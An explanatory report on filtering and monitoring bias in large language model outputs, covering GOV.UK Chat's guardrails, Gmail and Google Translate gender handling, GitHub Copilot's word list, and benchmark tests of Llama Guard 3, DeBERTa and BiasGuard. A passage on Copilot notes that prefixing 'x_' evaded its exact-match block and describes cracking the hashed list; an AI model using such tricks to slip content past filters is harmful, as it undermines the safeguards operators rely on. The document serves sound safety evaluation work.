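# Filtering Bias in the Responses of Large Language Models, Before and After Delivery

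## How a response is checked before and after it reaches the user

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from very large collections of human writing, and it also learns the stereotypes in that writing. Developers train models to avoid the worst of these stereotypes, but the training is imperfect, so many developers also place an output filter between the model and the user. The filter checks the generated text and can release, block, rewrite or flag it before the user sees it. Engineers usually call such a check a guardrail, which *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk.

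Some biased text gets past any filter, and some kinds of bias do not show in a single response. Companies and outside researchers therefore also use post-delivery monitoring, which measures bias in delivered responses and the effects of those responses on users. The results can lead to refinement, which means changing the filter's rules, the score at which it acts, its classifier or the model itself.

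### The path of one answer

Companies rarely describe their filters in enough detail for an outsider to follow a response through one. Dong and colleagues left the products of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google out of their review for roughly that reason. The British government has published much more about GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses the guidance on the government's website to answer questions. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, officially launched the chatbot in its phone app on 14 May 2026 (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026).

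The Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a public record of the version piloted that autumn, describes what the system does with a question such as how to apply for free childcare. Software first rejects the question if it contains a pattern that looks like an email address, phone number or card number. A language model then sorts the question by type, since a greeting needs different handling from a request for guidance. The system searches about 100,000 pages, split into some 700,000 passages, and sends the closest matches to one of Anthropic's Claude models, which writes an answer. Another call to a language model checks the answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice, and the user sees it only if it passes.

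The developers added this last check in July 2024, and their design record, *Output guardrails* (2024), gives the reasons. A red team (testers who try to make a system misbehave) had drawn out problem answers that the developers did not think they could prevent with better instructions to the model. They considered three designs. A separate model call for each rule would have been flexible and easy to inspect, but slow and expensive. A single call holding all the rules would have been faster and cheaper, but its long prompt was more likely to fail. They expected a model fine-tuned for the job to be accurate, but it needed a large training set and repeated retraining. With a pilot deadline close, they chose the single call and used OpenAI's GPT-4o for it.

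GOV.UK Chat has since moved to Claude, but the check still has the same structure. According to the developers' guide *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, as of April 2026, the checking model returns "False" if the answer is acceptable, or "True" followed by the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. The guide's examples of unwanted content are personal information, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal. They do not include stereotypes, and the full rules are in a private repository. GOV.UK Chat is therefore a good example of where a filter is placed, but it provides no evidence of how well a filter catches bias.

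After delivery, the service stores the question, the answer and the individual model outputs for 12 months. The original plan, *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), gave two reasons for keeping such records: to allow later analysis and, in case of a liability claim, to show how the system had behaved. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* (2025) adds a third, to find problems that the team's own testing missed. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), automated monitoring flags possible safety and quality issues for a person to review, and staff also read logs.

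People can read only a sample of the responses. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot and the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, or about one for every 22 questions. The team noticed that some users got no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so it gave the chatbot the ability to ask what they meant. The data scientists require each such change to improve at least one of six criteria, such as factual accuracy, without making the others worse, and nobody may patch the system for one particular query. None of the six explicitly mentions bias, though "reputational safety" covers inappropriate content and would presumably include glaring bias.

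### What a filter can do with a response

Releasing a good answer takes the least work of any outcome, but the check still adds a delay because it runs on every answer. In testing, GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to respond, including writing and checking. Many chatbots hide such waits by showing words as the model produces them. The Government Digital Service tried this and users liked it, but adopting it would mean redesigning some of the guardrails, because a check that needs the finished answer cannot run before the user starts reading.

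When a filter blocks an answer, the user loses all of it, including any good parts, and sees an error message or a refusal instead. In 2024 the GOV.UK developers considered telling users which rule an answer had broken. They settled on one general message, which is simpler to build but gives users little idea of what to ask differently. In the most recent figures, the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. The remaining 12% can't all be attributed to the filter, because unclear questions and gaps in the guidance also leave people without answers.

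A system can rewrite an answer that fails a check instead of withholding it. Guardrails AI, an open-source toolkit that Dong and colleagues reviewed, composes a corrective prompt, has the model write the answer again, and repeats the check on the new version. If writing takes eight seconds and checking takes two, an answer that passes the first check arrives after ten seconds and an answer rewritten once arrives after twenty. The second version may also omit something the user wanted, and the user has no way of knowing that a first version existed.

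The last option is to flag the response for a person to review. Human judgement is the best available on a doubtful sentence, but it takes minutes or hours, and few people will wait that long in a chat. A live service will usually have to send the flagged response and review it afterwards, which protects only later users. British government guidance, *AI Insights*, bases the choice between blocking and flagging on how much risk the service can accept and how accurate its classifier is.

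### Stereotypes, imbalance and two kinds of harm

A stereotype is a generalisation that attributes a trait, role or behaviour to people because of the group they belong to. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, give the example "Gay men are not very masculine". The sentence presents all gay men as alike, sets them apart from straight men, and makes the trait a test of who really belongs to the group. Their definition also covers stereotypes that are not hostile, such as praise that casts an ethnic group as a "model minority".

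Representational imbalance is a skew in how often, or in which roles, groups appear across many responses, measured against a stated reference. If a chatbot writes 100 stories about surgeons and 95 of the surgeons are men, the stories are imbalanced relative to equal shares of men and women. The imbalance would be smaller if the reference were the actual share of men among surgeons, and it might vanish in a country where nearly all surgeons are men. Someone has to choose the reference before the imbalance can be measured.

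Both of these concern how a text portrays a group, and researchers call the damage representational harm. According to Corvi and colleagues, this harm lies in entrenching social hierarchies, and it can occur even if nobody suffers an immediate, measurable loss. Allocational harm concerns who gets what. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) describes how it arises when a model helps decide something, such as which job applicants to interview or whether a loan application is convincing. One text can involve both harms. A summary that makes women's CVs sound "supportive" and men's "decisive" stereotypes both groups, and it may also keep someone from getting an interview. But output filters check wording, so a stereotype filter cannot detect unfair rejections by a hiring tool that returns only "reject".

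### One response, a pair of responses, many responses

How many responses a checker needs depends on the kind of bias. It can often detect a stereotype in a single response, but it must compare responses to detect unequal treatment, and it needs many responses to detect imbalance.

Unequal treatment may not be visible in a single response. If a user named Emily asks for career advice and gets a sensible paragraph about nursing, nothing in the paragraph is wrong, but her name may have affected it. Finding out requires a counterfactual test, which means sending the same request with only the group or name changed and comparing the responses. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) automates the comparison by measuring how far the two responses differ in meaning, and records a failure when the difference exceeds a set limit.

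Bouchard recommends masking gendered words before comparing the exact wording of two responses, because "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work" should count as the same answer. Some differences are appropriate, as when medical advice depends on a patient's sex. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so two responses to the same prompt will differ a little. One mismatched pair is therefore weak evidence of bias, so testers average over many pairs.

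Imbalance is even harder to see in a single response. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models and counted which traits appeared together. In stories from three of the models, women had administrative jobs far more often than chance would explain. Any one of those stories shows only a woman who works in an office, which gives a reader no reason to object.

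A check like the one in GOV.UK Chat receives a single answer, so it can catch a stereotype but will miss the other two kinds of bias almost entirely. Software could in principle run a counterfactual test before delivery, but it would have to generate a second answer to an altered version of the question, roughly doubling the computation per response. Developers more sensibly run such tests before launch or on logged prompts. Detecting imbalance usually requires a large batch of responses, from either testing or logs. A list of ten great scientists or a set of four images can be visibly lopsided on its own, but most responses do not include enough people for that.

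### Missed bias and false alarms

Many services check prompts or responses with a guard model, a separate model trained to classify text against a safety policy. Such a classifier typically produces a score, and the filter acts when the score reaches a set threshold. Bouchard, for instance, uses a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 and counts a response as stereotyped at 0.5 or above.

The filter can make two kinds of error at any threshold. The numbers below, invented for illustration, describe 1,000 responses, of which 20 are biased.

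| | Filter flags the text | Filter passes the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased (20)** | 18 caught | 2 missed (false negatives) |
| **Unbiased (980)** | 49 wrongly flagged (false positives) | 931 correctly passed |

The filter failed to flag 2 of the 20 biased responses, a false negative rate of 10%, and wrongly flagged 49 of the 980 unbiased ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Although both rates are fairly low, 49 of the filter's 67 flags were wrong, because unbiased responses are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces more flags than the biased responses do. If the filter blocked every response it flagged, it would block nearly three unbiased responses for each biased one.

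Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more bias through. In 2024, the GOV.UK developers focused on false alarms, because these would restrict what the chatbot could do, and judged missed problems acceptable in a closed pilot. That was reasonable for a small group of testers, but it is harder to defend for a service open to everyone. The right threshold also depends on when the check runs. Before delivery, a false alarm can deprive a user of an answer, while afterwards it takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, so monitoring can be more sensitive than the filter.

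### Why bias is hard to label

Measuring either error rate requires knowing the correct label for each text. People can usually label slurs and threats correctly, and a word list can catch some of them, but bias often has no telltale word. In *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama (2023) trained a stereotype classifier and tested it on the sentence "The baby loved the presence of the caring mommy." The words that most influenced the result were "caring" and "mommy", which match a familiar stereotype about women. But the sentence would also be ordinary in a children's book, and a filter that blocked it would be a nuisance.

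Quoted stereotypes are also hard to classify. A student who asks why Victorian doctors opposed university education for women needs an answer that repeats what those doctors believed. Corvi and colleagues use a framework that separates an utterance's wording from its purpose. In this case the wording is a stereotype, but the purpose is to report it. A classifier that receives the answer without the student's question lacks much of the evidence for whether the answer reports the stereotype or endorses it.

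Replies that criticize a stereotype have the same problem, because they usually have to state it. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), annotators rated the safety of such replies and agreed exactly on the score for English ones only 46.3% of the time. Most scores were within a point of each other, but the paper treated the English safety ratings as unreliable. A filter has no firm standard to learn from if trained readers cannot agree on whether such a reply is safe.

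Some generalisations are true. Most nurses in Britain are women, and a user who asks about the nursing workforce should be told so. But *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that even a factually correct stereotype can do harm, because constantly tying a trait to a group reinforces the existing hierarchy. Le Jeune and colleagues asked their raters separately whether an association was harmful and whether it was common in real life. If the harm does come from repetition, blocking one accurate sentence in answer to a direct question is a poor remedy. Repetition should be measured across many responses, because it does not show in a single one.

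Finally, the people who label the texts disagree, and models do worst on the texts those people disagree about. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four datasets. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much the humans agreed with each other. The annotators' demographic group mattered much less. Teams usually resolve disagreement by combining the ratings. Le Jeune and colleagues had about eight people rate each association and called it harmful only if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5, a rule they acknowledge undercounts harm. The choice of rule affects the measured error rates. If three of eight raters find a sentence harmful and the team goes with the majority, flagging that sentence counts as a false positive.

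## Gmail and Google Translate: blocking or rewriting gendered text

Google had to choose between blocking biased text and rewriting it several years before chatbots became common. In 2018, it stopped Gmail from suggesting gendered pronouns, and Google Translate began offering feminine and masculine versions of some sentences. Both products are simpler than a chatbot, so the drawbacks of each approach are easier to see.

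### Smart Compose's pronoun ban

Gmail's Smart Compose suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a Reuters story from November 2018, reports that a Google research scientist discovered a problem with its pronouns that January. He typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Smart Compose suggested the follow-up "Do you want to meet him?" He hadn't indicated the investor's gender, but the software had learned from human writing, and men have long dominated finance.

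A team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds. Paul Lambert, Gmail's product manager, told Reuters that none proved free of bias or worthwhile, but its story does not describe them. The team then banned gendered pronouns from the suggestions. When a user typed "I love", Smart Compose might suggest "you" or "it", but never "him" or "her". Google told Mashable that the ban was already in place when the feature launched in May 2018, so the company caught this fault in testing.

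According to Lambert, the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have suggested something. In those cases, the user only had to type the pronoun. A wrong guess could do more harm, because a hurried user might accept it and send a client an email that called her "him". Smart Compose assisted with 11% of the messages sent from Gmail's website, so even a rare error would have reached many people.

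The ban also removed correct pronouns. After "My mother is in town and I'd like you to meet", the obvious next word is "her", but Smart Compose could not suggest it. A narrower rule would have blocked pronouns only where the person's gender was unclear from the email, but the software would then have had to work out whom each pronoun referred to, which was hard in 2018. Agolo, a startup whose software summarised business documents, told Reuters that it could not always match pronouns to names, so it included extra sentences for context. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, said of Google's choice, "The only reliable technique we have is to be conservative."

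Other gendered words still caused trouble elsewhere. Reuters found that Google's and Apple's phone keyboards completed "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman".

### Google Translate shows both versions

A translation service can't solve the problem by withholding its output, because the user needs a translation. English usually requires "he" or "she" where Turkish has the single pronoun "o". Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, acknowledged that the service had tended to give masculine translations for words like "doctor" and "strong" and feminine ones for "nurse" and "beautiful". From December 2018, it translated "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

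According to *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018), a classifier first decided whether the Turkish sentence left the person's gender open. Turkish speakers often omit the pronoun, so searching for it would not have been enough. "Biliyor mu?", for example, contains no pronoun and can mean either "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google therefore trained a neural network on thousands of sentences that people had labelled as gender-neutral or not. Johnson estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous in this way.

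For an ambiguous sentence, the software had the translation model generate a feminine version, a masculine version and one with no gender specified. The engineers had trained the model to do this by sorting its training examples into feminine, masculine and ungendered groups and adding a marker for the desired gender at the start of the sentence. The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

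A final check compared the feminine and masculine versions. Each had to have the correct gender, and everything else had to match exactly. If one version had "really" where the other had "actually", the user saw only the default translation. Without this rule, Translate could have introduced a new bias by describing women and men in different words.

Because the check was strict, Translate showed both versions for only about 60% of the eligible queries. By Johnson's figures, 1,000 Turkish queries would include about 100 ambiguous ones. About 60 of those would get both versions, and the other 40 would get a single translation in whichever gender the model produced.

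### Rewriting a finished translation

Google changed the method in 2020 because the original was hard to extend to more languages. Johnson (2020) explains in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that each source language needed its own classifier and a lot of labelled data to train it. The model also wrote the feminine and masculine versions independently, so they often differed in ways unrelated to gender and failed the final check.

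In the new method, Translate first produces one translation as usual. If the source is gender-neutral and the translation is gendered, a second model rewrites the English translation in the other gender. The software then checks that the two translations differ only in gender. They usually do, because the second model starts from the finished sentence and is unlikely to make unrelated changes, such as replacing "really" with "actually".

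The engineers needed millions of sentence pairs to train the rewriter, so they made them by swapping the pronouns in ordinary English text. Some pronouns have more than one possible replacement. "Her" becomes "him" in "I met her" but "his" in "I met her boss", so the engineers used a language model to pick the more plausible candidate. The rewriter produced the right gender 99% of the time.

Google counted a translation as biased if it specified a gender that the source did not. For Turkish, the old method reduced such translations by 60% compared with the original Translate, and the new method reduced them by 95%. For Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, the new method reduced them by at least 90%.

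When Translate decided to show two versions, it was right 97% of the time, whereas only 27% of the flags from the hypothetical filter in the previous section's table were correct. Translate's task is much easier because a reviewer only has to check whether the source states a gender, not judge whether anyone would find the sentence harmful. The reviewer can also find the fault in a single translation by comparing it with the source. A chatbot's filter seldom has anything comparable to check an answer against.

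Google's definition of bias is narrow. Under it, an unsupported "he is a nurse" is as biased as an unsupported "she is a nurse", although only the second repeats the stereotype. The definition also does not cover the traits that a text attributes to women or men.

The feature also offered only "he" and "she". Google said in 2018 that it was thinking about non-binary gender. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021), which Johnson co-wrote, studied how to rewrite English with the singular "they". That would suit a product with room for only one suggestion. Smart Compose could have offered "Do you want to meet them?", though "them" might have seemed to mean several investors. If the email had already called the investor "she", "them" would also have dropped a gender the writer had chosen to specify.

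### What blocking and rewriting cost

Blocking was a reasonable choice for Gmail because its users were already writing the email and only had to type a few more characters. Translate's users could not supply a missing translation themselves, since many of them presumably did not know the other language. Most chatbot users are in a similar position. If a filter blocks an explanation of a tax rule, the user who asked for it can't write it themselves.

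The pronoun ban was also much simpler to build, because the software only had to recognise words such as "him" and "her" in a suggestion. While the user waited, Translate had to work out what the source text indicated about gender, write an alternative and compare the results. According to Johnson, the engineers had to limit the complexity of the first classifier to avoid slowing the service down.

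The two approaches also fail differently. When Gmail's ban blocked a harmless pronoun, the user got no suggestion, but no biased text reached anyone. When Translate failed to produce an acceptable pair, it showed the default translation, which might be the guess the feature was meant to correct. If a wrong guess would do serious damage, blocking is the safer choice.

Showing every gendered version works only for short texts about very few people. A sentence about a doctor and a patient, both of unstated gender, has four possible combinations. A story with ten such characters has 1,024, so a chatbot has to pick one.

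Neither the ban nor the rewriter changed what the underlying model had learned. If Google had lifted the ban without changing anything else, Smart Compose would presumably have gone back to suggesting "him" for investors.

### Word lists and GitHub Copilot

The pronoun ban amounts to a very short word list. Longer lists are among the oldest filters, and Google already banned slurs and expletives in its predictive tools. Developers like such lists because they are easy to build and extend, and anyone can see why the filter blocked something.

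GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as programmers type, came with a list of 1,170 words. GitHub stored them as hashes, numbers computed from the words, so that the software could recognise a word without containing a readable list. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, adapted a password-cracking program, which hashes guesses and looks for matches, to decode the list. *Banned*, a notice from NYU, where Dolan-Gavitt taught, reports that the list applied to both the programmer's input and Copilot's output. Besides offensive terms, it contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment.

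In a GitHub forum thread, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, programmers complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code containing "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where software has to record gender or sex. A programmer writing a script to test a chatbot for gender bias would presumably have had the same problem. Another user suggested adding "x_" to the front of a word to get around the block, which shows how easy it is to evade an exact match.

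GitHub may have changed its approach since then. Its *Application card* for the same feature describes content filters that block harmful or offensive suggestions, but does not mention a word list. The card warns that when Copilot helps describe a code change, Copilot may repeat offensive terms already in the change.

### Why a word list is a poor test for stereotypes

A word list cannot distinguish an insult from an ordinary use of the same word. "Lesbian", for example, appears in both abuse and wedding announcements. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied a list first compiled to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions, which developers later used to remove web pages from a large collection of training text. The list removed 42% of the pages that were probably in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned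 English. In a sample of removed pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were not offensive or sexual. This list filtered training data, but an output filter that matches words would make the same mistakes.

In *Performance and Risk Trade-offs for Multi-word Text Prediction at Scale* (2023), Vashishtha, Prasad and colleagues at Microsoft tested a word list in a setting much closer to Smart Compose. They built a text predictor, simulated people typing with it, and compared an in-house list with several trained classifiers. Each filter checked the user's text first on its own and then with the prediction added.

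The list let through the fewest harmful predictions. On sentences about nationality, it cut the share of harmful predictions from 46% to 2%, while the best classifier cut it only to 29%. But the list also halved the typing that the predictor saved users, from 12.7% without a filter to 6.4%. Even on Amazon reviews, which contained little objectionable text, the savings fell by 35%.

The list stopped so much harm largely because it suppressed text about the groups themselves. It blocked "All Azerbaijani should be thankful", which the researchers had labelled harmless. It also treated nationalities differently because it contained only some countries, so a user writing about Ukraine lost predictions that a user writing about China still received. These figures come mostly from artificial sentences, many of them written to elicit harmful predictions, so the share of harmful predictions would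 be different in real use, but the list's coverage would still be uneven.

A stereotype also need not contain any offensive word. Vashishtha and colleagues give the example "You don't look like a Mexican". A word list could plausibly match only "Mexican", and banning that word would also block reviews of Mexican restaurants. "Do you want to meet him?" contains no suspicious word unless the developer is willing to ban "him", as Google was.

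### The Google news alert of February 2026

In February 2026, a Google news alert spelled out a racial slur in full, which should be the easiest case for a word list to catch. The alert was about an incident at the BAFTA film awards, where John Davidson, a campaigner with Tourette's syndrome, had blurted out the word while members of the cast of *Sinners* were on stage, according to TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for ‘Sinners’ News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026).

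OECD's *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the slur in a Google news alert to an AI system, but Google says AI was not involved. In a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word*, the company explained that its system had recognised a euphemism for the slur on several web pages and mistakenly put the slur itself into the alert, and that "Our safety filters did not properly trigger". Google did not specify in that statement whether those filters used a word list.

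By Google's account, the publishers had softened the word and Google's software reversed the change. Any system that substitutes words can introduce a fault absent from the original text, so a filter needs to check the final version, as Translate does after rewriting a sentence. The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologises For Racial N-Word News Alert In BAFTA Controversy Coverage* reports that Google removed the alert from users' devices and was working on better guardrails for its push notifications.

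## Llama Guard 3 and BiasGuard: classifiers tested on stereotypes

Developers usually use a guard model to catch stereotypes that a word list would miss, such as "You don't look like a Mexican". Meta's Llama Guard is widely used, but its third version did poorly when two research teams each tested it on stereotypes. In one test, a smaller classifier trained on biased text did much better, but it could still raise a huge number of false alarms in a live service.

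### How a guard model labels a text

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) made the first version of the classifier by training Llama 2, an ordinary language model, to classify conversations. The developer sends the guard model the conversation to check and a written policy, which is a numbered list of categories with descriptions. The prompt also specifies whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's response.

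The guard model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories the text violates. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the response is unsafe, and it falls under the category for criminal planning.

Although the answer is a single word, the software can get a score from it. A language model calculates a probability for everything it might write next, so the filter can use the probability of "unsafe" at the start of the answer as the score it compares with its threshold.

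Meta's red team labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses for training and testing. In some training examples, the engineers deleted the violated categories from the policy and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply whatever policy its prompt contained, so a developer can add a new category, such as one for stereotypes, without retraining the model.

Meta's original policy had no category for stereotypes. The closest one, "Violence & Hate", covers slurs, hateful sentiments and statements that advocate discrimination. A stereotype such as "Women are naturally better at looking after children" is none of these. A developer can add a category for it, but a short description may not make up for training data that presumably contained few stereotypes this mild.

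### A benchmark of 46,781 texts

In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models detect bias in 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets. They wanted a way to audit training data, but the same classifiers could also check a chatbot's responses.

Each text has labels for the characteristics it targets: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. A text that targets none of them counts as unbiased. Some datasets contain mostly hate speech, while others contain stereotypes. In StereoSet, for example, "My professor is a Hispanic man" counts as biased when followed by a claim that he entered the country illegally, but not when followed by a statement that he is a legal citizen.

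The researchers compared two ways of using a language model. In the prompting tests, they gave Llama Guard 3 and general-purpose models a policy with a category for each characteristic. The policy explicitly covered stereotypes and listed text that challenges a stereotype as safe. In some runs, the prompt also included five or ten labelled examples, which software chose for their similarity to the text being tested.

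The other approach was to fine-tune smaller language models, such as DeBERTa, on about half of the texts. Each model had nine outputs, one for each characteristic. The researchers tested both approaches on the remaining texts, after removing 3,657 that closely resembled a training example.

### What the F1 score measures

The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased, and recall is the share of biased texts that the classifier flags. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

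The hypothetical filter in the report's first table flagged 67 responses, 18 of them correctly, and missed 2 biased ones. Its precision was 27% and its recall 90%, which gives an F1 of 41 on the 0-to-100 scale that Majumdar and colleagues use.

F1 ignores the unbiased texts that a classifier correctly passes, and it depends heavily on how common bias is. About 70% of the benchmark's texts are biased, so a program that flagged every text would have a precision of 70%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 82. An F1 in the eighties is therefore much less impressive on this benchmark than it sounds. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, scored 87.5 with ten examples in the prompt but wrongly flagged 75% of the unbiased texts.

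### Good at hate, poor at stereotypes

The table gives F1 scores on six of the datasets. Llama Guard 3 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B had ten examples in the prompt. DeBERTa-v2-XL had the best overall F1 of the fine-tuned models.

| Dataset | Content | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa-v2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| ToxiGen | AI-written hate speech | 84.1 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
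| RedditBias | Stereotypes | 67.0 | 79.9 | 85.2 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 35.9 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 16.8 | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0.0 | 91.5 | 100.0 |

Llama Guard 3 performed about as well as the others on hate speech, but much worse than they did on most of the stereotype datasets. Its F1 of 0 on BEC-Pro means that it correctly flagged none of the biased texts. It did much better on WinoQueer, which contains stereotypes about LGBTQ people. Majumdar and colleagues still conclude that guard models are not good enough to use directly for detecting social bias.

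Across all twelve datasets, Llama Guard 3 scored 75.2. It missed 36% of the biased texts and wrongly flagged 19% of the unbiased ones. DeBERTa scored 93.8, mostly because it missed fewer biased texts (4.7%). It wrongly flagged 22.5% of the unbiased ones, slightly more than Llama Guard 3 did.

The examples in the prompt helped Llama Guard 3 only when they were relevant. It scored 68.9 with the policy alone, 75.2 with ten similar examples, and 65.6 with ten random ones. A developer who pastes the same few examples into every prompt could make the filter worse.

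The comparison favours DeBERTa, because it had trained on thousands of other texts from the same datasets. Texts in a dataset often share a format, and a classifier can learn the format along with the bias. DeBERTa's perfect score on BEC-Pro may be a sign of this. StereoSet is probably a better test, because its biased and unbiased texts can start with the same sentence. DeBERTa scored 77.2 there, which is fairly modest, since a classifier that flagged everything would score about 67 if the two kinds of text were equally common in the sample.

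Some of the labels would also be a poor basis for an output filter. The prompt lists "The woman is cooking" as an example of bias and "The woman is physically strong" as safe. A filter that applied such labels would block many harmless stories.

One BBQ text describes two men at a party, a Sikh looking after people's safety and a Muslim trying to pick up drunk women. It concludes that the Muslim probably harassed a woman. The conclusion fits the story, but the text is labeled "biased" because the conclusion matches a stereotype. Another text, in which an atheist turns out to have several wives, is labeled unbiased because polygamy is not a stereotype of atheists.

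Llama Guard 3's low score on BBQ may therefore be partly due to labels that can reasonably be disputed. A single story with a Muslim harasser is not necessarily prejudiced, though a pattern of such stories would be a representational imbalance.

### Speed and unequal protection

DeBERTa took a median of 102 milliseconds per text, compared with 371 for Llama Guard 3 with ten examples in the prompt and 591 for Llama 3.1 70B. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller fine-tuned model, took 13 milliseconds and scored 92.0, but it wrongly flagged 33% of the unbiased texts. The times are not strictly comparable, because the prompted models ran on an online platform and the fine-tuned ones ran on a single graphics processor.

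Even the slowest of these would add little delay to a service as slow as GOV.UK Chat. Speed matters more to a company that checks millions of responses a day and pays for the computing time.

A classifier can perform well on average and still protect some groups poorly. Majumdar and colleagues calculated a false negative rate for each of the nine characteristics and compared the highest with the lowest. The gap was 21 percentage points for DeBERTa, 27 for Llama 3.1 70B and 76 for Llama Guard 3. Detection was consistently weaker for nationality and physical appearance. The word list that Microsoft researchers tested had a similar fault, because it contained only some countries. Anyone could find those gaps by reading the list, but finding them in a trained classifier requires a labelled test set for every group.

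A text counts as missed in these rates if the classifier flags it under the wrong characteristic. This error matters less for a filter that blocks any biased text than for an audit of which groups the bias affects.

Texts that target two characteristics at once were even harder to detect. ToxiGen includes a claim that "asian moms are trying to brainwash their kids", which the benchmark labels as bias about both gender and race. For texts that combine gender and race, DeBERTa's false negative rate differed by about 30 points from its rate for texts about only one. The gap for gender and sexual orientation was 28 points. Llama 3.1 70B had smaller gaps of 9 and 16 points, respectively.

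Only about 12% of the biased texts target more than one characteristic, so DeBERTa had few such examples to learn from. More training data might help, but nine characteristics already make 36 pairs, and each characteristic covers many groups.

### When one response in a hundred is biased

Biased texts are presumably rarer among a chatbot's responses than in the benchmark, where they are the majority. If 1% of a service's responses were biased and DeBERTa made errors at the same rates as in the benchmark, then out of 100,000 responses it would catch 953 of the 1,000 biased ones and wrongly flag 22,275 (22.5%) of the 99,000 unbiased ones. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The lower share of biased texts alone would reduce its F1 from 93.8 to about 8.

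Blocking every flagged response would withhold nearly a quarter of the service's answers. Having people review the flags instead, at one minute each, would take about 387 hours.

The classifier should raise far fewer false flags on ordinary answers, such as a recipe or an explanation of a tax rule, because the benchmark's unbiased texts are unusually hard. Many of them mention a group and reverse a stereotype or argue against one. One Reddit commenter complains that people "think every black person is a criminal". The benchmark does not measure the false positive rate on ordinary answers, so the lower rates in this table are invented. In all four rows, the classifier is assumed to still catch 953 of the 1,000 biased responses.

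| False positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% (benchmark) | 22,275 | 4% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1% | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 91% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, about half the flags would be wrong. If a classifier catches nearly all the bias, most of its flags will be right only if its false positive rate is lower than the share of responses that are biased. A company should measure both figures on its own traffic before blocking stereotypes automatically.

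The remaining false flags would be concentrated in answers about race, religion and gender, which most resemble the benchmark's hard cases. A student writing about discrimination might lose many answers, while someone asking for recipes noticed nothing. Majumdar and colleagues warn that such errors could silence marginalised groups, and they recommend using the classifiers to support human decisions.

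How rarely bias occurs also affects which version of DeBERTa is preferable. The researchers trained one version normally and another with adjusted penalties for mistakes, to offset imbalances in the data. The adjustment reduced the false negative rate from 7.5% to 4.7% and raised the false positive rate from 20.3% to 22.5%. This improved F1 on the benchmark, but in the example of 100,000 responses, it would catch 28 more biased ones and add 2,178 false flags, or about 78 for each extra catch. The normal version would therefore be better for a filter that blocks responses.

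### BiasGuard's rules and reasoning

A classifier that flags a rebuttal of a stereotype has recognised the stereotype but missed that the writer is arguing against it. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) tries to fix this by training a model to reason through written fairness rules before it classifies a text.

Under these rules, the model first identifies the group and the behaviour that the text associates with it. It then compares the text with definitions of bias and identifies the type of statement. A sentence that denies a stereotype counts as unbiased. If a sentence repeats someone else's view, the classification depends on whether the speaker agrees with that view. "Muslims are all terrorists" counts as biased under the rules, but "Africans are trafficking Africans in Libya" does not, because it counts as a factual claim.

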